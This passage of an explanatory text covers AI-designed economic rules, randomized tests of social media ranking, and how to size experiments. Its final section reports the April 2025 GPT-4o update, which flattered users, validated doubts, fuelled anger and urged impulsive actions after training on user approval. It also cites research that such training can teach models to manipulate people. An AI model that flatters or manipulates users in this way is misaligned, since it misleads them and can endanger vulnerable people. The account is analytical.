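Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a player who contributes all 4 of her coins gets as much as one who contributes all 10 of hers. This makes up for an unlucky start but gives the richest player little reason to contribute.

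### How the system learns a rule that wins votes

Koster and colleagues call their procedure Democratic AI. It has five steps.

1. They collected records from about 4,000 people who played pilot versions under various rules.
2. They trained recurrent networks to predict each player's next contribution, much as other researchers built imitation players in order to steer individuals.
3. They added a model of voting. In the pilots, the best predictor of someone's vote was her payout relative to the coins she started with. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are these relative payouts, added up over ten rounds under rules A and B, an imitation player votes for A with probability
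$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(q_A - q_B)}}.$$
4. They trained another network by reinforcement learning to divide the fund. Its score was the number of votes it could expect against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other human-made rules in a simulated tournament.
5. New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, which they knew only as "referee A" and "referee B", and then voted. The new data could improve the imitations for another cycle.

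The vote influenced which rule the group played under for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the four votes. Nobody could gain by voting for a rule they didn't prefer, and a single dissenter still had a 25% chance of getting her way, compared with none in an ordinary majority election.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
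| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with less. It also returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins, so free riding was unprofitable. Koster and colleagues describe the rule as combining ideas from across the political spectrum.

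The learned rule didn't win everywhere. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) breaks the votes down by starting coins. When the head player had 10 coins and the others 2 each, only 43.5% of votes favored the learned rule over the liberal egalitarian one, although the imitation players had predicted 51.3%. The 372 votes are weaker evidence of a defeat than they would be if votes within a group were independent. Of the 15 combinations of starting coins and human-made rival, this was the only one in which real voters and imitation players preferred different rules.

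The 61 human referees whom the network beat were former players who practised for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote. They rewarded tail players too little for giving generously from small endowments. But they had practised on only a handful of games, while the network had trained on about ten million simulated ones.

### A winning rule that leaves the group poorer

Three people can use a majority vote against the fourth. A hypothetical example with the same game shows how the training objective would reward this. The head player has 10 coins and each tail player has 4. Under Rule A, which is libertarian, everyone contributes all their coins. Rule B returns only 1.1 coins to the head player for each coin she contributes, and divides the rest among the tail players in proportion to their contributions. Suppose she contributes only half her coins under Rule B because she gains so little.

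| Per round | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Head player puts in | 10 | 5 |
| Each tail player puts in | 4 | 4 |
| Head player ends with | 16 | 10.5 |
| Each tail player ends with | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Group total | 35.2 | 32.2 |

Rule B costs the group 3 coins a round and the head player 5.5, but each tail player gains about 0.8. Over ten rounds, a tail player's relative payout rises from 16 to about 18.1, so under the voting formula she has a 95% chance of voting for B. The head player will almost certainly vote for A. The expected vote for B is about 2.85 out of 4, so training would select it.

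The rule trained on simulated selfish players was harsher, paying out mainly to the tail players. When real people played under it, the head player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out, including the majority the rule was meant to please. A majority that needs a minority's money therefore has a reason to treat that minority tolerably. The flatmate who has to get up at six lacks this protection because she contributes nothing the others would miss, and her one vote counts the same whether she loses five minutes of sleep to autoplay or an hour.

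Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger but reply that it is less acute in their game because, as in most real economies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They also suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, as laws often do. The first reply applies only when the minority is rich. The second would work, but somebody has to decide what counts as harm. An objective that forbids leaving anyone much worse off than under Rule A excludes B. If the comparison is instead with a fund to which nobody contributes, B is allowed, because the head player gets 10.5 coins under B and would get 10 with no contributions. Koster and colleagues present voting as a way for researchers to avoid choosing an objective, but adding a minority safeguard requires part of that choice.

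### Training on the total return

A designer can avoid counting votes by training the system to maximise the group's total return. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues did this in a game about a shared resource (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025).

A pool starts with 200 flowers. In each round a "manager" offers flowers to four players, who choose how many to keep and how many to return. Returned flowers grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200, and once it is empty it can't recover. The group can sustain a full pool indefinitely if everyone keeps about 29% of each offer. Anyone who keeps more does better than the others in that round.

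The researchers trained imitation players on 537 games and then trained a manager to maximise the total number of flowers the players kept over 40 rounds. New groups played under this manager or one of three simple rules, with 40 groups for each.

- Equal offers invited free riding, and only 5% of these games lasted to the end.
- Offers proportional to what each player had just returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players. Someone who returned nothing once got no more flowers, so she had nothing to return and could never get back in.
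- An even mixture of the two kept all four players in for 30% of games, but earned little.
- The learned manager kept 65% of games going, more than half of those with all four players. Its groups earned about 150% more than those with proportional offers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and rises with inequality, fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2.

The learned manager typically excluded people who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Equality was not part of its objective, but equal sharing kept more people in the game to replenish the pool.

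The researchers then tried to write such a rule by hand. If $R$ is the number of flowers in the pool and $c_i$ is what player $i$ returned in the last round, her next offer is

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

With a full pool, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 flowers the rule shares about a third equally, and at 180 only a tenth. Until the pool is almost full, the rule rewards those who give back, and then it includes everyone.

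Players earned as much in total under this handwritten rule as under the learned manager, with less inequality. After the manager was retrained on more data, players earned more under it than under the handwritten rule, but with more inequality. They still preferred the handwritten rule, rating it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

That comparison was a little unfair to the learned manager. Players under the handwritten rule read how it would share the flowers, while those under the learned manager read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the difference in ratings may come from these explanations. But Koster and colleagues could hardly have written a comparable explanation of the learned manager, because even they found its policy hard to understand.

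Researchers have begun to use learned policies as a source of ideas for simpler rules. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner for players who share resources only with their neighbours in a network, and condenses its policy into two readable rules. The rule for networks where some players have many more neighbours than others protects players on the edge from poverty traps, rewards contributions from those in the middle and limits how much the hubs accumulate.

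### Taxes for simulated workers

In *The AI Economist* (2020), the best-known attempt to learn economic policy, Zheng, Trott and colleagues chose the social goal themselves. They built a small simulated world in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The workers learn to earn money without too much labour, while a planner learns tax rates that maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Because the two are multiplied, a 10% gain in either raises the score equally, and a rich economy in which one worker owns everything scores zero.

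The learned taxes scored 16% better than those from a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the workers had learned to pay less tax by shifting income between years. But training involved no human data. When Zheng and colleagues tested a learned policy on paid participants from Mechanical Turk, it achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's formula, but scored higher on a measure that gives poorer people more weight.

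In a later version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that past data don't show how people will behave under a new policy. Their simulated workers do adapt as the taxes change, but they are rational by design, so the claim holds for real people only to the extent that real people respond the same way. The paper warns against applying its conclusions to any real economy.

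*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several researchers from these projects, adds a political objection. The original tax plan took more than half of each additional unit of income at every level, and up to 80% at lower incomes. The planner returned the revenue in equal payments, so poorer workers could still come out ahead. Voters might well reject the plan anyway, and the planner's objective did not take their opinion into account.

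### When the rules change, so do the players

Democratic AI uses human data, but it still faces a version of the Lucas problem, because models that imitate how people behaved under old rules may mispredict how they will behave under a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox because designers need good models of people to find a good rule, but can't model people well until those people have lived under it.

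*HCMD-zero* (2022) addresses this by starting from a random rule and repeating the whole cycle with new people each time. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven cycles this produced a rule more popular than strong human-made ones, without researchers having to choose the rivals for training. The common-pool study is also reassuring because its imitation players correctly predicted how people would do under the handwritten rule, which was not in their training data.

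These successes all come from games with four players. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitations can miss sudden changes in a whole group's behaviour, such as the spread of telephones once enough people owned one to make them worth having. They also see no guarantee against participants who act strategically to influence the rule. If the head players in a pilot knew that a network was learning from them, they could refuse to contribute whenever a rule favoured the others. The network would then learn that such rules fail and end up with one that favours the rich.

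### What ten rounds of experience can justify

Participants in Democratic AI voted after ten rounds with each rule, in a session of 20 to 30 minutes. The preprint reports that the best predictor of their vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off. Such a vote may be a reasonable way to choose a rule for four more rounds of a game, but a tax or a market rule also affects savings, careers and people who never took part.

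The common-pool researchers partly addressed the worry about inexperience by having groups play three games in a row. Earnings rose from game to game under the learned manager and fell under proportional offers. But this experiment measured earnings rather than votes, and people might still tire of a rule that makes them richer. Koster and colleagues also leave open whether their participants would have voted differently if they had read a description of the rules or known that an AI had designed one of them.

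Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this approach democratic. They argue that democracy also involves leaders who are accountable for their decisions, organisations that represent particular groups, and deliberation in which people may change their minds. A system that adds up existing preferences leaves these out. They fear that calling it democratic could help hand political decisions to the companies with the most data and computing power.

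Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, and they hope that language models will also help people deliberate. But according to an article in Communications of the ACM, AI-mediated deliberation risks diluting democracy in the same way, because it leaves out the slow work of people dealing with one another.

Koster and colleagues defend their work more narrowly, as a research method for finding rules rather than an "AI government", and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt any of them. That is a good answer to the charge that machines would rule, but whoever prepares the ballot still has power. The preprint even describes the researchers' choice of rival rules as a way of keeping humans in control, though those researchers don't have to live under the result.

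People also need to understand a rule to contest it. Koster and colleagues therefore gave the Democratic AI network no memory, so that its payouts depend only on the current round and fit on a simple chart. Participants called the result more transparent than an equal split. An equal split is at least as easy to follow, so they may have been expressing general approval rather than judging transparency. The common-pool manager did have memory, but a version without it performed almost as well, so a simpler design need not perform much worse.

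### Rules for the shared account

The video app's operator could use these methods to search for household rules, but it should ask the flatmates to vote only on rules that it can state in one sentence. One might be "Autoplay stops at the earliest bedtime anyone has set for the next morning." Another might let the others keep watching on their own screens.

Before the vote, the flatmates should agree on what no majority may impose, such as sound in the living room after someone's bedtime on a work night. They should then live with each rule for a fortnight, including some early mornings, and see how it affected each of them. With only four people, they can also discuss the rules first and may find one that nobody wants to vote against. Thousands of sellers in a market can't all discuss the rules together, so the market's operator should publish the losses for each group of sellers alongside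 the vote total and let those groups propose rival rules.

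## Testing what the system does to people

Before a market's operator can publish each group's losses, it has to work out which losses its new rule caused. Sellers may have lost money because of the rule, the season or a new competitor. Similarly, if the video app's users start going to bed later in June, its operator has to work out whether the app or the lighter evenings caused the change.

People often don't notice what influenced them, so asking users won't settle how a system affects them. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and position didn't change how relevant, trustworthy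 or well made they thought a post was.

Comparing people who chose a design with people who didn't is no better. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that by the end of August more than 60,000 people were using MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky that favours constructive posts. If MySky users turn out to be calmer than other people on Bluesky, that may be because calm people chose it.

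Random assignment, as in an A/B test, avoids both problems. It makes the people who get the new design and those who get the old one alike, on average, in everything else, including how light their evenings are. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the design caused the difference.

A team can still mislead itself by choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results. Suppose a new design has no effect and the team measures ten independent outcomes. By the usual standard, each outcome has a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Careful researchers therefore preregister a test, which means publishing which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them before they see any results.

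The comparison also has to run for a long time. Facebook's removal of quality terms from its ranking looked good after a month but bad after two years, and the company could learn this only because it kept the comparison running. An operator can do the same by choosing its holdout group before launch and keeping it for months.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In January 2024 the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited researchers to submit new ways of ranking social media posts, with $60,000 in prizes. The organisers said in the call that they would measure outcomes related to conflict, well-being and information. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a test of three winning entries and two rankers that the team chose itself. The team's two choices use text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that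 paid part of their cost.

Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each time someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged. The server took half a second for everybody, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

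Several of the rankers draw on bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The simplest version is Diverse Approval. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican ($s_R$) and an average Democrat ($s_D$) would find a post, and the post's score is the lower rating:

$$b = \min(s_R, s_D)$$

A post that delights one party and disgusts the other might get ratings of 5 and 1 and so score 1, while one that both find fairly interesting might get 3 and 3 and score 3. X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, rely on a similar idea but use ratings from real people. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate the model's guesses, so a poor result for Diverse Approval is only weak evidence about bridging with real ratings.

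The table gives changes relative to the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.

| Group | What the ranker did | People | Polarisation | Reported experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Left the feed alone | 2,729 | | |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, curiosity and the like | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 |
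| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, fearmongering and outrage | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should value | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* |
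| All five rankers | | 6,980 | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The groups total 9,709 people, everyone who kept the extension for at least a week. Stray and colleagues report a sample of 9,386, which counts only those who had also completed the opening survey. About 53% of these people answered at least one of the two later surveys, so the findings about attitudes are based on roughly 5,000 people. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but the rankers started between 6 September and 21 October and the last survey was in mid-January, so people had used the new feeds for three to four months when they answered it.

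### What changed and what didn't

Polarisation here means affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The team asked people to rate each party's voters from 0 to 100 and to say how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. The combined measure fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the rating scale alone, the gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees from around 40, though this result narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues equate this change with reversing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. About half of the change came from people cooling towards their own party, so only about half reflects warmer feelings towards the other.

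The team had registered ten main outcomes. A strict correction for testing that many requires a result that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time. Based on the published figures, chance would produce the polarisation result about 2% of the time, so it fails. Some evidence still supports the result, since four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and all five estimates point the same way. But the estimates share one control group, so a fluke in that group would shift all of them together.

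The fall in reported experiences passes the strict test. The team asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. Add News did worst on these measures and best on polarisation, so an operator that measured only one of the two would launch or drop it depending on which it measured. The written statement of aim needs to specify how to weigh them, since the experiment can't determine that.

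The estimated effect on well-being is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations either way, so any average effect was small. The team also found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. The result for news knowledge is less informative because its margin of error is more than twice as wide. Even Add News, which the team designed to increase knowledge, did not measurably increase it.

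By the published averages, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. In the monitored browser, the sample spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X, so these changes are about 7% for Facebook and 11% for X.

These averages may not cover all five rankers. They almost exactly match the figures for the two Jigsaw rankers, probably because the analysis compares people who started on the same date, and the other three rankers started a month later. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives 0.29 minutes less on Facebook, 0.12 less on Reddit and 0.13 more on X. Unlike the others, Diverse Approval reduced time on X, by half a minute.

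The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team titled its announcement *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. That claim is fair for the three platforms together, where total time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, a drop that could be chance. It is less fair for Facebook, where users would have spent less time under four of the five rankers, and Facebook's managers would decide whether to adopt those rankers.

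### Why other experiments found more, or nothing

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported a larger effect from a shorter test in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 Americans use X through a similar extension for ten days, with their feeds unchanged for the first three. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. One experiment moved flagged posts down the feed, and another added extra ones.

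People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The team found no significant change in how much people used X. In surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. If the team had surveyed people only within the feed, it could have mistaken a passing mood for a lasting change.

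In earlier experiments, run during the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in date order, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources, fewer reshared posts or fewer political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes measurably affected polarisation.

The researchers changed different things, which may explain much of this. Piccardi and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments were too diffuse, because a post from a like-minded source can be civil and a recent post can be vicious. Their experiment removed about 91% of exposure to the flagged posts. A later experiment on X supports their argument. According to Stray and colleagues, it switched people between the ranked and date-ordered feeds and did not change affective polarisation, so X itself can't be the whole explanation.

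The effect may still depend on the platform. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankers started, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. But that sample was little more than half the size of the full one, and when they left out only the heavier users of X, the effect was the same as in the full sample.

The amount of exposure also differed. Piccardi and colleagues chose people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts and told them to use X every day, only in the browser. They had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could keep using their phones, where the extension didn't work. The teams counted time differently, but that alone can't explain the gap between 44 minutes and the Challenge's 3.

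An effect may build up over months, or it may fade as people get used to a new feed. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment and say they don't know whether the effect lasts. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust, and suspect that their own figure measures the lasting effect.

Chance may explain the rest. The 95% interval for the 2.1 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so an estimate below about 2 would not have been significant. When tests can detect only large effects, the significant effects they find tend to be overestimates. The matching result in the opposite direction makes it unlikely that the effect is due to chance alone, but its true size could easily be 1 degree. The two headline figures also measure different things, since the 2.1 degrees concern only the other party and the 1.5 degrees concern the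 gap between the two parties.

### How many people a test needs

To compare two equal groups, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each, where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.03, the answer is about 17,400 people per group.

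Measuring everyone before the test reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation between people already exists at that point. If earlier and later answers correlate at $\rho$, the team needs only $1 - \rho^2$ times as many people. With $\rho = 0.8$, that is 36% as many, or about 6,300 per group.

| Effect ($d$) | The same effect on bedtime, if bedtimes have a standard deviation of an hour | People per group | With a baseline measure ($\rho = 0.8$) |
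|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.8 minutes | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 3 minutes | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 6 minutes | 1,600 | 570 |
| 0.2 | 12 minutes | 390 | 140 |

By the same reasoning, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.034 with all five rankers pooled, or about 0.05 with a single ranker. The three rankers without a significant effect on polarisation may therefore work as well as the other two. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, a page in a library of such designs, rates the evidence for moving civil posts up the feed as "Emergent", which seems right.

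Such tests are expensive for outsiders. More than 255,000 people started the project's screening survey, and recruitment cost over $400,000, or about $43 per person in the final sample. At the same price and response rate, getting 6,300 people per group to answer a later survey would cost about $1 million. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the project's authors, also mentions the difficulty of constructing outcomes and the engineering that content filters require.

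An operator already has users, so it only needs to collect their answers. If nearly everyone gets the new design, most of the uncertainty comes from the holdout group, which needs only half the number given in the table. For an effect of 0.03 without a baseline measure, that is about 8,700 people.

A small operator can't detect effects this small on broad outcomes such as well-being. With 2,000 users in two groups and a good baseline measure, the video app could detect a change in bedtime of about 4.5 minutes, which is good enough for its purpose. So a small operator should test the outcome its design is most likely to move. For other outcomes, it can use designs already examined in larger tests, or agree with similar operators to run the same test and combine the results.

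It should also avoid reporting "no effect" when the test could have missed a small one. Even if those 2,000 users showed no difference, the new design could still be making people fall asleep three minutes later on average.

### Effects that spread between users

These calculations assume that one person's design doesn't affect anyone else, which isn't true in the shared flat. If the app turns autoplay off for the flatmate who gets up at six and leaves it on for the other three, she still hears the television. The test would show that turning autoplay off did her no good.

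The remedy is to assign whole households, so that flatmates get the same version. This takes more people, because flatmates resemble one another and each adds less new information. For households of $m$ people whose outcomes correlate at $\kappa$, the team has to multiply the sample by $1 + (m-1)\kappa$. With households of four and $\kappa = 0.3$, the factor is 1.9, so the sample per group rises from 6,300 people to about 12,000.

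Assigning households to different versions of a system doesn't help when the system changes what video makers produce, as when posts became angrier after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. The new videos reach every household, whichever version it was assigned. An operator could launch a change in only some countries or languages, but it would be comparing a few places that differ in many other ways.

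Stray and colleagues could not measure such effects but expect them to help. They reason that less polarised users should share less polarising material, and that creators should write more constructively if that brings them readers. The first effect is plausible, but the second depends on the classifiers, because creators will write whatever scores well. While preparing the test, the team dropped a classifier for "nuance" that had mostly learned to recognise long comments. If a platform had ranked by it, writers would have learned within weeks to pad their writing.

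### Checks that don't need the operator's consent

Browser extensions let outsiders run experiments on platforms that never agreed to them. In *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature* (Zaske, 2026), Michael Bernstein, senior author on the ten-day experiment on X, says that previously only the platforms could understand and shape their algorithms. Extensions also let outsiders see what an operator's ranking does. In an audit that Bernstein led with Ziv Epstein, 715 American users of X let an extension collect both the feed that X ranked for them and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model judged which of 19 basic values each post expressed, and the researchers compared these with the values users had reported holding.

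According to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026), the values in posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with the user's own, compared with −0.15 for posts that X's ranking amplified. The researchers attribute this to replies, which people tend to write when a post annoys them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's ranking gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that maximum weight, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight if all other interactions were likes.

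The audit measured what X showed people, but not how the posts affected them. It is also old, since the researchers recruited participants in the autumn of 2024. When the study came out in August 2026, X's former head of product replied that the ranking had since changed (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). Outsiders can't easily verify that without running the audit again.

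Test accounts give quicker results. An auditor can open two accounts on the video app, have a script close one at midnight and leave the other running, and record what the app offers each. If the second account gets more cliffhangers late at night, that is evidence of how the policy responds to late viewing. The test can't measure any effect on sleep, because scripts don't sleep. Operators may also detect the test accounts and treat them differently.

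Users can also download their own histories and donate them to researchers. These records include phone use, which browser extensions miss, and may go back years. But they contain only what the operator chose to store, and they come only from volunteers. Without random assignment, the records can't show whether late-night viewing caused bad sleep or resulted from it.

Researchers can build the feed themselves on a more open network such as Bluesky. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment in which 2,000 partisan Americans used one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks. One favoured engagement, one showed posts in date order, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. The third feed reduced people's exposure to moralised and emotional posts about the other side and made their beliefs about how others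 discuss politics more accurate.

George and colleagues propose to detect steering from behaviour alone. They fit a neural network with only four internal units to one person's record of choices and rewards, then use it to calculate where the person's preference would settle if the rewards stopped. In a game with two options, that resting point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards, so people who had leaned slightly away from one option now clearly favoured it. An auditor would flag anyone whose resting point lies outside the range found among people nobody was steering.

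The method has worked on data from two laboratory games, but a feed offers thousands of options, and nobody has measured the normal range of behavior for feed users. The method would also flag someone whose habits changed because she started working nights. Still, donated records could supply the missing data, and a regulator who has to judge an operator's own risk assessment could use the flags to decide where to look.

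### Results that should stop a launch

The operator should decide before the test which results would stop the launch, because afterwards the operator will have reasons to explain bad results away. For the video app, the list might look like this, with limits invented for illustration.

1. The 95% interval for the change in bedtime includes a delay of more than five minutes. This also stops the launch when the test was too small to rule out such a delay.
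2. Viewing time or satisfaction during viewing rises, but fewer people say the next morning that they stopped when they wanted to.
3. More people than in the control group fall asleep at least an hour later than before, even if the average hasn't moved.
4. Users start setting later bedtimes than the holdout group does.
5. People leave the app or stop answering surveys at different rates in the two groups. The missing people may be the ones whom the design harmed.
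6. The harm is larger in the third month than in the first, or the benefit has gone by then.
7. People who live with users of the new design sleep worse, although they don't have it themselves.
8. The only benefit is in an outcome that the team didn't register. The team may be right about it, but should run a new test to find out.

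## Correcting a system already in use

A list of test results that should stop a launch helps only if the tests measure the right things and the operator follows the list. In April 2025 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. The test results had mostly looked good, but staff had given a warning before the launch. OpenAI withdrew the version within days and then published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

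### How the update came to flatter people

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two posts on the episode, explains how the company trained such updates. Engineers take an existing model and train it on examples of ideal responses. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them.

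The April update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. Williams and Carroll had already found with simulated users that training on thumbs-ups can teach a model to manipulate people.

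An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let $p$ be an answer's score on the primary signal, $u$ its score for user approval, and $w$ the weight on approval, so that the reward is

$$r = (1-w)\,p + w\,u.$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1 - w$, the honest answer scores $8 - 3w$ overall and the flattering one $6 + 3w$, so the honest answer scores higher when $w$ is below one third. A change that raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead by 7.4 to 6.6. Two such changes raise $w$ to 0.4 and put the flattering answer ahead by 7.2 to 6.8, so a team that tested each change separately would miss the problem.

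OpenAI admits that the real update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a milder case. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

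### Why the tests let it through

| Check before launch | What it covered | What it revealed about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test sets | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Nothing; results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Nothing; none of them tracked it |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Nothing; users seemed to like the new version |
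| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, its word for this kind of flattery, but no test in the launch process measured it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

The A/B test was missing a measure, but its more serious fault was that it asked people to judge a model while that model was flattering them. According to four employees, people who tried the new version were also more likely to come back daily. Flattery can evidently raise return rates too, so for a chatbot they need to be checked against something else.

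The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company relied on good figures despite the bad impression the model had made, a decision it now calls wrong.

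### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the earlier version by Tuesday morning and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

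OpenAI withdrew the faulty version within five days, which is quick for a product with 500 million weekly users. It is harder to say what OpenAI went back to.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. The Times reports that it was an update from late March, known internally as GG, and that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", which included both GG and its successor. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. It didn't release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. OpenAI therefore took five days to correct the worst version and more than three months to correct the underlying fault.

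The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how many people would have had a crisis anyway, or which version of the model contributed. Average satisfaction is a poor way to detect such crises because they are rare. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average whatever happened to them.

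OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

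In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, which is where flattery mostly causes trouble. OpenAI told the Times that it had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

### What ChatGPT is for, and what its makers count

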